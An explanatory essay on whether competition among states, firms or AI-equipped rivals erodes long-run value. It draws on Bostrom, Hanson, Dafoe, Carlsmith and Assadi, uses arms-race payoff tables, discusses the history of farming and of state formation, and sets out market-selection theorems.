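# Whether Competition Makes the Long-Run Future Worse, Whoever Controls AI

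## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Futurists often ask whether competition will make the future worse over centuries or millions of years. Pessimists argue that states, firms and other rivals compete for resources, and that whatever makes a rival more powerful tends to spread. Because power and goodness are different things, they conclude that after enough competition the world will probably lack much of what people care about. The argument comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence because its conclusion seems to follow even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

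The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, predicted how colonists would behave at the frontier of space from selection alone, without guessing at their preferences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described paths on which intelligence and technology keep advancing while everything worth caring about disappears. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collected cases of rivals sacrificing what they care about to keep up with one another. Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, included the problem among the long-term risks from AI and called it value erosion. In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished several versions of the worry that people tend to confuse.

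### The argument in steps

No one author puts the argument in exactly this form, but most versions need all five of these premises:

1. Power stays divided among rivals, none of whom can overrule the rest.
2. Some traits, values or practices bring their holders more power than others do.
3. The traits that bring power differ from the traits that make a future good.
4. Gains build on one another, so whoever wins power now is better placed to win more later.
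5. Nothing stops the process.

The conclusion is that, given enough time, the traits that bring power come to dominate the world, and good things last only where they help someone compete or don't make competing harder.

A world of divided power, or multipolar world, is one in which several independent powers compete and none can overrule the rest. The present system of states is an example. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) describes the great powers as living in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can make and enforce laws over them and force is everyone's last resort. The opposite is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an order can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of the world under it. A world government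 or a permanent alliance could be a singleton, but so could a global tyranny, so the term doesn't imply approval.

Divided power matters because one well-meaning country can't escape competition on its own. Suppose it taxes drudgery and subsidises music, friendship and leisure inside its borders. Bostrom replies that selection would then act between countries. Those that put everything into output would outperform it, and in the long run it would shrink into irrelevance, disappear or give up its policy.

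Selection pressure is anything that makes some traits, values or practices gain resources or copies faster than others. Nobody has to intend it. Bostrom illustrates it with human attitudes to having children. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does this, because few people have any great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would probably evolve preferences closer to that goal, perhaps a direct wish for offspring or a strong aversion to contraception. Organisations face similar pressure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that once one group adopts an advantageous practice, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

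The strength of selection pressure depends partly on coordination and the pace of technological change. Hanson (2008) imagines that some of our descendants strip their environment as fast as possible while others try to disturb it as little as they can, and says that the eventual mix depends on how strongly they coordinate. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that when technology changes quickly, a practice that helps at one level of technology may not help at the next, so it has no time to spread everywhere. He gives this as one reason many practices that look like handicaps survive today, such as the heavy restriction of nuclear power, an example he admits is controversial. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that such practices would last once technology stopped advancing.

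The premise that power and goodness differ has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that they are different concepts, is hard to deny. Bostrom notes that if a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would have to call the result good. Power and goodness could still go together in practice, so the argument needs the strong version, that rivals can often gain power by giving up something good, such as leisure, privacy or care for the weak. How often they can do that, and how much they gain by it, are empirical questions, and nobody has good data on them for the distant future. Carlsmith points out that the argument also rests on an unstated assumption, that good things exist mainly because someone with power wants them to. If consciousness or friendship came automatically with intelligence, competition would not remove them.

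The argument also depends on accumulation. If every contest began with the sides equal, a ruthless power could win this century and have no advantage in the next. When gains accumulate, even a small advantage can matter, and the losers need not die out. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from a slower kind of defeat, in which agents who live rich and enjoyable lives survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps falling. He counts this as a disaster too, because other agents use up resources that could have supported more such lives.

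Assadi names three things that might stop the process: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their competitors.

### Who is in charge

Humans and AI systems do not appear in the five premises, which is why people who accept the argument say it holds whoever controls AI. When Dafoe lists the forms of life that competition might spread, he writes "countries, companies, autonomous AIs" and treats them alike. Bostrom is just as neutral about what would count as a loss, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. The catastrophe he describes is a rich and technologically advanced world without anyone who is conscious and whose welfare matters. Humans could begin moving toward such a world without any machine disobeying them.

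The argument still applies if every developer aligns its AI systems, meaning that the systems pursue the goals their owners or designers intend. Each government and firm would then have tireless, obedient AI systems, but its rivals would have equally good ones. If one of them could gain an advantage by cutting something valuable, its AI systems would make the cut more efficiently than its human staff would.

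Still, although the form of the argument is neutral about who controls AI, who is in charge can make a large difference to whether its premises are true. Bostrom warns that the "long run" could be quite short, because minds that run as software might copy themselves almost instantly. In the other direction, Assadi points out that AI systems whose goals never change could enforce laws indefinitely, which might allow some group of people to choose a course for civilisation and keep to it. And if one power rules alone, the premise of divided power is false and the argument doesn't apply, at least between powers. Bostrom adds that a singleton would still have to manage competition among its own members or lose its hold. So "whoever controls AI" is a fair description of what the argument assumes, but it is too strong as a forecast.

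### From an unchosen future to a bad one

Strictly speaking, the premises lead to a future that nobody picked, which could be fine. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition pushes the world along a course that almost none of the competitors, or anyone else, would have picked. His test is whether the world's actual course differs, in a significant and lasting way, from the one that the actors who were dominant before the competitive process began would have chosen deliberately if they could. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied doesn't count, because it lies within the range of bargains they might have struck. Nor do markets or elections that somebody set up on purpose. He also sets near-term extinction aside and considers futures in which civilisation survives.

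On his account, competition could produce such a future in two ways. One set of practices could stay advantageous indefinitely once technology stops changing. Or competition could change what the actors themselves want. A later chance to stop competing and choose would then not undo this, because whoever chose would already hold the values that competition had favored.

Assadi says explicitly that an evolutionary future is not bad by definition. It is measured against what the powerful would have chosen, and their preferences may be terrible.

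Dafoe calls the bad case value erosion. He started from a narrower worry, that developers racing to build AI will skimp on safety, and noticed that the same reasoning applies to other values. In an intense enough contest, decision makers have a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. The later chapter cites a company using this reasoning: Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for Congress included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. This shows that an executive was ready to use the argument, but not that the trade-off was real.

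Dafoe himself defines value erosion fairly loosely, as competition spreading forms of life that lock in bad values. Assadi interprets it as a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential through competitive pressure, which is stricter and easier to work with. Under this definition, a world full of reasonably happy people could still suffer from value erosion if something enormously better had been possible.

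Assadi states the further premise needed to get from an evolutionary future to value erosion, which is that the best possible futures are drastically better than merely good ones and that competitive fitness tracks goodness only imperfectly. Few people will dispute the imperfect tracking, and the argument depends mostly on the claim about the best futures. Assadi supports that claim by pointing out that the number of people who ever live could be anything up to an extremely large figure, and that the quality of their lives could presumably vary widely. Someone who thinks value adds up across all those lives will conclude that a civilisation only somewhat off course could lose nearly all the value it might have had, while someone who thinks a decent, comfortable world already contains most of the possible value will see the same change as a modest loss. Assadi claims only that value erosion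 may plausibly be an existential risk, and leaves the question of how good or bad an evolutionary future would be to later work.

Technology and rivalry have shaped the last two centuries, and people have become richer, healthier and freer, which seems to contradict this argument. Bostrom calls confidence in that record the Panglossian view and gives two reasons to distrust it. First, past progress may have been luck, and we can't tell from the record whether it was. Even if life on nearly every planet died out before anyone could ask the question, the few who did ask would still look back on an unbroken run of success. Second, even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the good trend might not continue. He says he aims to replace that confidence with agnosticism, and he does not claim that the bad outcome will happen.

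Dafoe replies more specifically that human wellbeing and liberty may have risen after the industrial revolution because machines made human labour more productive, so that national power came to depend on an educated, free and supportive citizenry. AI could reverse this if it makes human labour much less valuable and leaves governments with less need of their citizens' support. This explanation is plausible, but it covers a single period of two hundred years and is hard to test. It also seems to be about human work, whereas the original argument was about human values.

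### Labour, values and the things valued

Carlsmith usefully separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. In much of today's work, one person supplies all three, working on their own behalf and for their own benefit, so it is easy to assume that losing one means losing all three. Carlsmith doubts that real agents divide up so cleanly, but the distinction still separates three worries that people often treat as one.

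Carlsmith thinks that in the long run, human workers won't be able to compete with AI at almost any kind of work. Assadi defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than humans, so anyone who expects such systems already accepts this. Job losses on this scale would upend economies, and people might in time lose their influence. But in the example, where a machine takes the guard's job, the parent still gives the orders, and the children may be safer than before.

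Whether anyone can align AI is a separate question. If alignment fails, the parent buys the machine and it protects the wrong thing, or protects the children in a way the parent would hate. But good aims could be harder to build into a machine than crude ones, perhaps because they are harder to measure, and that would put anyone who insists on them at a disadvantage. Carlsmith treats this as one way goodness could be uncompetitive, and one that technical progress could remove.

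Now suppose the machine works perfectly. A neighbour across the road has no children, wants only to own more houses, and has an equally capable and obedient machine. The parent spends part of the household's money on the children, refuses to lie or threaten to get ahead, and sometimes stops to ask whether the whole business is worthwhile. The neighbour puts every penny into the next house. The main question from here on is whether the parent can keep up, or more generally, whether good values can compete once alignment has succeeded. The parent might be able to keep up, by copying most of what the neighbour does, and could strike a deal with many rivals to slow down. A deal is much harder to reach with a neighbour whose values are locust-like, Carlsmith's term for values that treat growth and the consumption of resources as ends in themselves.

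## How rivalry can leave every side worse off: arms races, farming and the state

The parent and the neighbour can agree to slow down only if both of them lose by racing. Competition is called negative-sum when, as in that case, every participant ends up worse off than under some available alternative. The usual example is an arms race.

### An arms race in numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, each produce 100 units of output a year. Each government spends either 5 or 20 units on arms and leaves the rest to its people. Security depends on the balance between them, so they are as safe if both spend 5 as if both spend 20. But if one spends 20 while the other spends 5, the stronger state can extract land, tribute or trade terms worth 30 units from the weaker one. The 30 is an invented figure, and the result depends on its size. The table shows what each state has left after arms spending and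 any gains or losses from the other.

| | B spends 5 | B spends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 5** | A has 95, B has 95 | A has 65, B has 110 |
| **A spends 20** | A has 110, B has 65 | A has 80, B has 80 |

If B spends 5 units, A ends up with 95 by spending 5 and 110 by spending 20. If B spends 20, A ends up with 65 by spending 5 and 80 by spending 20. A is 15 units better off spending 20 in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both states spend 20 and end up with 80 each, when they could have had 95 each if both had spent 5.

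Once both states are spending 20 units, neither gains by cutting its spending alone. A state that cuts to 5 saves 15 units but loses 30 to the stronger side. The race continues as long as the stronger side can extract more than 15. If it could extract only 10, each state would gain by cutting no matter what the other did, and they wouldn't need a treaty. An arms race therefore depends on weapons being good for taking things, and better defences could end one.

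This can happen even if neither government is aggressive, because both may be afraid of being the one with 65. It also doesn't matter whether people or AI systems run the two governments, provided each looks after its own side. If one power rules alone, it has no rival to race against.

Now suppose the two states sign a treaty to spend 5 each. Each is still tempted to cheat, since a state that cheats gets 110 that year instead of 95. But the treaty can hold if cheating leads to losses later. If the other state responds by going back to 20 for good, the cheat gains 15 units in the first year and loses 15 in every year after. Cheating then brings no net gain to a government that values each year's output at least half as much as the previous year's. Most governments are probably that patient.

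This calculation assumes that the victim notices within a year and survives to respond. If the stronger side could extract 60 units instead of 30, the treaty would hold only if governments valued a unit next year at least three quarters as much as a unit this year. If the stronger side could conquer the weaker one outright, the weaker side could not punish it later. A treaty that easily controls a rivalry over trade terms may therefore fail when taking the lead once is enough to win everything, as some people fear is true of the race among AI developers.

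### Moloch and the objection to it

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* is probably the best-known essay on traps of this sort. Moloch was a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, and the title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where he stands for a civilisation that consumes its own people. Alexander uses the name for any process in which one competitor gives up something they value to get ahead, the others have to give it up too, and nobody ends up ahead. He discusses more than a dozen examples, including arms races.

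In one of them, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters their waste, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every owner runs one, they each earn $700. But an owner who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only the $1 of damage that the farm does to itself. So, as in the arms race, each owner does better by switching off, whatever the others do.

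In another example, rats on an island have plenty to eat at first and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. Then some rats give up art and spend the extra hours looking for food. These rats leave more offspring than the others, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

Carlsmith objects that the essay doesn't properly separate negative-sum traps from contests in which one side's values are a handicap. The two are easy to confuse in the rat story, which fits either description depending on what the surviving rats want. If they would still love to make art but can't do so and survive, they are in the same position as the fish farmers, and an agreement to have fewer young would make them all better off. If the survivors are the rats who never cared for art, they have lost nothing they value and have no reason to join such an agreement.

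The arms race can show the same thing. Suppose B's rulers enjoy weapons for their own sake and value each unit of arms as much as three units of anything else. If both states spend 20, B's rulers value the outcome at 140, with 80 from what is left and 60 from the weapons. If both spend 5, they value it at 110. The treaty now leaves B 30 worse off and A only 15 better off, which is too little to compensate B for agreeing. Carlsmith makes this point about rivals with locust-like values, arguing that no deal will stop them because they like building weapons.

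The distinction affects whether a decent state should hold back first in the hope that a rival will follow. Doing so can make sense if the rival hates the race as much as the state does, but it is just a loss if the rival enjoys racing. Carlsmith considers negative-sum traps the easier problem because nobody wants them, and he sees some hope that better technology will help rivals make commitments they can trust, though he isn't confident. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), a set of notes from a workshop where Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his talk, describes it as "Not at all clear" whether such coordination will happen and succeed.

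The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who hopes treaties will be enough. It mattered less for Alexander's purposes, because his remedy was to put something with good values in charge of everything, which would end both kinds of contest.

### How farming replaced foraging

Alexander also lists the spread of farming, and Assadi treats it as his main historical example of a change that competition imposed on people. In his account, farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers could move, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer.

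Surprisingly, the farmers who won seem to have lived worse than foragers. Assadi cites a 1995 review by the anthropologist Clark Spencer Larsen and a 2009 article by Patricia Lambert as evidence that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Most of the evidence comes from skeletons and includes shorter adults, more tooth decay and lines in the enamel where a child's growth had stopped for a time. Larsen also reported that birth rates rose, so the farming population grew even as its health declined, and population size determined who held the land. Assadi disagrees with Jared Diamond's description of farming as the worst mistake in human history, arguing that it wasn't really a mistake because no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent, and he thinks most of them would probably have refused to take up farming if they had.

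Later research supports parts of this better than others. Assadi describes his account of the fighting as a plausible interpretation of work such as a 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, who looked for traces of migrating farmers in the genes of living Europeans. Geneticists can now read DNA from ancient skeletons, and it shows a large replacement of people in Europe. The continent's first farmers descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, who mixed with the local foragers only gradually. DNA is much better at showing who replaced whom than how, because farmers who had bigger families would leave much the same genetic pattern as farmers who won wars. In some other places, including central Anatolia and the Zagros mountains of Iran, local foragers took up farming themselves, and it is harder to argue there that conquering newcomers forced them to.

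The evidence that early farming harmed health has held up fairly well. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. After adjusting for genetics, early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than the foragers who came before them, which suggests that they grew up hungrier or sicker and didn't just inherit a shorter height. The rest of the skeletal evidence is harder to interpret because, as James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992, a disease marks the bones only of people who survive it for long enough. A cemetery full of damaged skeletons may therefore contain a tougher population than one full of clean skeletons.

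The claim that no one chose farming is the hardest to check, since foragers left no record of what they wanted. It also needs qualifying, because a family that planted some grain after a bad season did make a choice, and probably gained by it. Much of the harm came later, as villages grew crowded and people could no longer go back to foraging on land that their neighbours had ploughed. People chose many of the steps but not the overall result. This is enough for Assadi's argument, because his test is whether the actors who were dominant beforehand would have chosen the overall course.

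Farming was less clearly a negative-sum trap. Both sides in the arms race prefer an available alternative, but foragers had no such alternative, as Assadi himself says. Farmers who cared more about having many children than about their height may have been content with farming. The foragers lost mainly because their way of life supported fewer people per square kilometre, which looks more like a disadvantage than a trap. A treaty to keep foraging would have had to bind every band on a continent for thousands of years, including any that preferred to farm.

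The damage from farming was not permanent either. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That period lasted about ten thousand years, but it ended when technology changed again. Farming is a precedent for permanent loss only if technology eventually stops changing, as Assadi assumes it will in the far future.

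### How competition shapes the way states treat their people

Farmers were also easier to rule than foragers. *The Origins of States*, an online essay on competing theories, describes Robert Carneiro's 1970 theory that groups fought over scarce farmland, and the losers submitted to the winners because the land beyond was too poor to live on. Another theory is about grain, which rulers could hoard and use to feed armies.

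The political scientist Morgan MacInnes, working with Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, has turned this kind of history into a general argument, which he presented at the same 2025 workshop where Carlsmith spoke. As Schaeffer recorded it, the argument starts from the observation that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Institutions that compete better will therefore tend to spread, whatever they do to people's lives. New technology changes which institutions compete best. MacInnes concludes that when competition is strong enough, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare. Grain would fit the pattern, because a crop that keeps well in storage seems harmless but favours a state that can seize the harvest and march on its neighbours.

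Schaeffer wrote that he couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". This is harsh, but the argument does have a real difficulty. Hardly anyone would deny that institutions affect both welfare and power, and the conclusion is only that harm can happen under sufficiently competitive conditions. A claim that cautious is almost certainly true in some cases. How interesting it is depends on how often, and by how much, the institutions that win are worse for people than the ones they replace, which only historical cases can settle.

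Dafoe had already studied this mechanism in his doctoral research on whether anyone controls technological change. He imagines selection operating at several levels. A small group can live more or less as it likes, but its way of life needs resources to last and spread, which brings the group into economic competition, and eventually it has to deal with an armed neighbour. A society can pass both tests and still fail because it exhausts its environment. Conquest can be rare because officials anticipate it, and a government that reforms because it imagines losing a war is responding to competition even if the war never comes. Dafoe compares these officials to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash.

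His main case is Japan. For more than two centuries, he says, the Tokugawa shoguns kept a feudal order with the samurai at the top and wanted little to do with the outside world. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but they don't dispute that it fell far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon and handed over white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government under the emperor set out to learn everything it could from the West. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, added that Japan held out for so long only because it was an island.

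Dafoe also mentions British electricity, following the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain at first relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local self-government. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, when it became too costly and the country moved towards a national grid. Parliament had in fact ordered a national grid in 1926, but Britain did give up an arrangement that suited its politics for one that cost less.

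These cases are good evidence that competition can take a choice away, but much weaker evidence that it makes people's lives worse. The reforms that followed Perry's visit brought conscription, but they also brought compulsory schooling and ended the legal privileges of the samurai, and it isn't obvious that an ordinary farmer's child was worse off overall. The British got cheaper electricity. In both countries the more competitive institutions were arguably better for most people, so evidence for the harm MacInnes warns of has to come from other cases.

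*Technological Change and the International System* provides broader evidence of this competitive pressure. Using two hundred years of data, it reports that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among states, and that governments' efforts to promote it are related to worries about foreign rivals. These findings support Dafoe's view of why technologies spread, but they aren't evidence of how those technologies affect citizens.

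Several scholars have found that war and rivalry don't push institutions in one direction. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that sovereign states with fixed borders won out in Europe partly because policies such as common weights and measures made their economies more orderly, which went together with a greater capacity to wage war. Merchants, as well as generals, presumably welcomed these standards. McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025) reach a mixed conclusion about inequality in *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*.

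Competition can also destroy the institutions that make a state strong. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) studies how rulers across Europe and Asia passed on power between 1000 and 1799. According to Political Science Now's summary of the study, *Why Some Old Eurasian Societies Developed Strong Governments and Others Didn't*, father-to-son inheritance made the heir clear, reduced fights among the elite and let rulers stay long enough to build up tax systems and loyal armies. By about 1300 most major Western European states had adopted this rule. In the Middle East, India and other regions closer to the steppe, repeated conquests by horse nomads kept disrupting it, so military competition left these regions with weaker institutions. MacInnes's argument assumes that the institutions that compete best will spread, but this may not happen when attacks come too often for institutions to become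 established.

*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the view, held by many historians who follow Charles Tilly, that rulers squeezed their subjects harder because they needed money for wars. It argues that leaders also face rivals at home and try to maximise their resources however much competition there is from abroad. If so, some of the harsh treatment attributed to foreign rivalry would have happened without it, and removing the rivalry wouldn't necessarily make rulers gentler.

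It is also uncertain how much military pressure countries still face today. Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that because Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, fear of invasion hardly affects how it designs its cities or housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but said that claims about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

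David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped to organise the workshop, told Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that came about because competing states needed their citizens. Dafoe gives much the same reason for the gains in welfare after industrialisation. If they are right, whether competition helps or harms citizens depends on whether the technology of the day makes them useful to the state.

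### Two states or many

Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, spoke right after MacInnes, and *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, by one of the organisers, calls Patell's talk a direct rebuttal. Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies become more common and unsuccessful ones die out. The players in such models don't need foresight. An equilibrium is a situation that persists because no player does better by changing strategy, or because no rare newcomer does better with a different one. Patell argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

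Even taken at face value, this result shows only that competition doesn't have to erode welfare. It doesn't show that two real states would reach the good equilibrium, since a game can have several equilibria and some of them may be bad. It also doesn't refute MacInnes's conclusion, which was about what can happen when competition is strong enough. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* says that Patell's equilibria emerge "under certain conditions" and gives competition between only two states as its example.

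The earlier arms race example, which isn't Patell's model, can show why the number of states might matter. If there are three states, and a cheat can extract 30 units from each of the others while they are still spending 5, cheating brings in 45 units more than keeping the treaty in the first year, up from 15 with two states. The later punishment is still only 15 a year, so the treaty holds only if governments value next year's output at three quarters of this year's or more. With five states the figure is seven eighths. Having more states also makes it more likely that at least one will try something ruthless. If each state has a 5 per cent chance of doing so per generation, that likelihood is about 10 per cent with two states and 64 per cent with twenty.

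But additional states can also help one another. Suppose the five states promise to defend any member that a cheat threatens. The other four, spending 5 each, have 20 units of arms between them, as much as the cheat. The cheat can extract nothing and has wasted 15 units, so cheating leaves even a government that cares only about this year worse off. The promise may not hold, though, because each ally would rather leave the defending to the other three. The outcome therefore depends on whether the states combine against a cheat or face it one at a time, as well as on how many there are.

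Some modelling suggests that three political units can be safer than two. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* (2024) compares models of two units with models of three, and finds that two-unit models tend to overestimate the likelihood of war and underestimate the likelihood that the units will join together peacefully. The paper is about how states form, not how they treat their citizens, so it doesn't test Patell's claim.

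A world of two states might not stay that way, either. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, model societies that evolve through conflict, in which more powerful states have the advantage. When outsiders have little influence, the model tends towards hegemony, in which one state dominates the rest. In their simple example, the hegemon has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare for everyone else. This can last a long time because the hegemon has no serious rival. Stronger outsiders would make hegemony less likely but would also bring back the arms race.

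## How small differences in growth decide which values hold resources

A group can lose nearly all its influence if another group's resources grow slightly faster over a long period. This can happen without an arms race or a conquest, even if the two groups never meet, neither wishes the other harm, and both get richer the whole time.

### The selection equation

Suppose one group's resources grow at a rate g1 and another's at a rate g2. Growth compounds, so over t years the two fortunes multiply by e^(g1 × t) and e^(g2 × t), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Dividing one by the other gives the basic equation of selection:

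R1(t) / R2(t) = [R1(0) / R2(0)] × e^((g1 − g2)t)

Here R1(t) and R2(t) are the groups' resources after t years. The ratio depends only on the gap between the growth rates, so a boom that raises both rates equally doesn't help the slower group catch up.

Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and both earn 5 per cent a year. The frugal owner spends 1 per cent of their fortune each year and the other spends 2 per cent, so the fortunes grow at 4 and 3 per cent.

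| Years | Frugal owner's fortune against the other's | Other owner's share of the total | Growth of the other owner's fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 20 times |
| 500 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% | 3.3 million times |
| 1,000 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% | 11 trillion times |

The frugal owner doesn't give up much. After about 70 years, 1 per cent of the larger fortune buys as much as 2 per cent of the smaller one, and from then on the frugal owner spends more each year than the other owner.

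Real groups may not fit the equation, because it assumes a steady gap in growth rates. A group that grows a point faster than another for one century and a point slower for the next ends up with the same relative wealth it began with. A government could also close the gap by taxing the frugal owner's fortune at one percentage point a year more than the other owner's. A power that ruled alone could therefore stop this kind of selection among its subjects. Rival governments would find it harder, since the frugal owner could move the money abroad.

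Values also have to pass faithfully from one generation to the next. Suppose that every 25 years a tenth of the wealth on each side goes to heirs who take up the other side's habits. The frugal side's share then settles at about 70 per cent and stays there. In human families, at least that large a share of wealth probably goes to heirs with different habits. AI systems that copied their goals exactly would have no such change in values, so the equation may fit the human past less well than a world where those systems hold the resources.

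Conquest can erase a lead built over centuries of saving. If the poorer owner seized half of the other's fortune in year 500, the two would be almost equal again. Finally, the equation sets no upper limit on wealth, and the last column of the table suggests that this is a serious omission.

### What markets select for

Economists have studied a version of this argument for decades, for reasons that had little to do with morality. In the mid-twentieth century, critics objected to the assumption in economic theory that managers maximise profits, because managers lack the information to do so. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that managers don't have to calculate anything. Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business will prosper and expand if it happens to act as a profit maximiser would, and will tend to lose resources if it doesn't. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection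 and Asset Pricing*, call the general idea the market selection hypothesis. They warn against taking the comparison with biological evolution too literally, because markets move wealth between decision makers and have no obvious counterpart to genes.

Alchian made a more modest claim than Friedman. Blume and Easley (2007) recall in *Market Competition and Selection* that he compared business to a race in which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection works only on habits that some competitor already has.

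Selection doesn't always favour profit maximisers either, because the firms that gain the most for their owners aren't always the ones that hold on to resources. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms face random losses and owners decide how much of the earnings to withdraw. Owners who want the highest expected value of dividends withdraw everything above a certain level. That caps the firm's reserves, so a run of bad years eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more in reserve have some chance of lasting for ever. After a long time, practically all the survivors may be firms that never maximised profits in this sense.

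The corresponding claim for investors is that those with accurate beliefs end up with the money. Alvaro Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that this holds among investors who are equally patient and choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more generally that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in complete markets, where people can trade in advance a claim that pays out in any given circumstance.

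Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a simple form of the theorem. It covers a finite number of investors, a bounded total of resources, and random events whose true odds never change. Each investor has a survival index:

s = ln β − D

The discount factor, β, measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.95 values satisfaction next year at 95 per cent of the same satisfaction now. D measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is the sum, over all possible events, of each event's true probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its true to its believed probability. D is zero when the investor's beliefs are exactly right. By the theorem, any investor whose index is below the highest in the market will vanish, meaning that their consumption tends to zero with probability 1.

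Suppose a fair coin decides each year which assets pay. Anna knows the coin is fair and has a β of 0.95, which gives her an index of −0.051. Ben wrongly believes that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, so his D is 0.020. If he is as patient as Anna, his index is −0.072 and he vanishes. But if his β is 0.98, his index is −0.041 and Anna vanishes, even though she is right about the coin. The market then prices heads at 60 per cent indefinitely.

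This happens through voluntary trade. Anna wants to consume sooner, so she sells Ben claims on her later income. She also bets against him on the coin and profits on average, but not enough to make up for the income she sells. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to an investor's satisfaction, then, apart from luck, the gap between their indexes replaces g1 − g2 in the selection equation. Here the gap is about one point a year, as it was for the two owners.

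The index doesn't include what investors enjoy. Economists would usually apply the theorem to private consumption. But if giving counts as spending, an investor who supports orphans and one who buys yachts do equally well, as long as they are equally patient and well informed.

The theorem fails in several conditions that resemble the real world more closely. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that attitudes to risk also matter in a growing economy, where the investor who is effectively less averse to risk survives. In standard models, people who strongly dislike risk also dislike having much more in one year than in another, so when they expect to be richer later, they have less reason to save now. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reports that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently and substantially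 wrong beliefs to dominate. When preferences are identical, wrong beliefs do disappear, but "excessively" slowly in the paper's calibrations.

Markets are also incomplete, since nobody can buy claims covering every circumstance of the next thousand years. Blume and Easley show that irrational optimists can then push asset prices so high that rational investors consume more now, save less, and eventually disappear from the market. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, models investors whose attitudes to risk and to the timing of consumption can vary separately. For broad ranges of plausible preferences, investors with less accurate beliefs dominate or survive alongside the others.

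Luck can also beat skill. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, illustrates this with a series of coin tosses and one trader certain of each possible sequence. Ten tosses would take 1,024 traders, one of whom is bound to bet correctly every time. In his main model, which has a continuous range of traders, a group with correct beliefs can vanish while the lucky members of a group with incorrect beliefs take over. This is a good reason not to infer that whoever holds the most resources had some superior trait.

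Investors may form accurate beliefs too late to benefit from them. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares investors who learn by different methods and finds that how fast they learn affects whether they survive. Bayesian learning, which updates probabilities by the standard rule, is optimal if the true explanation is among those the learner considers. An investor who uses an approximate version can do well for a while and still lose everything in the long run.

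So the claim that markets reward accurate beliefs is fragile. They seem to reward saving more reliably, since in several of these exceptions people win by saving more than their better-informed rivals.

### Whether selection favours patient altruists

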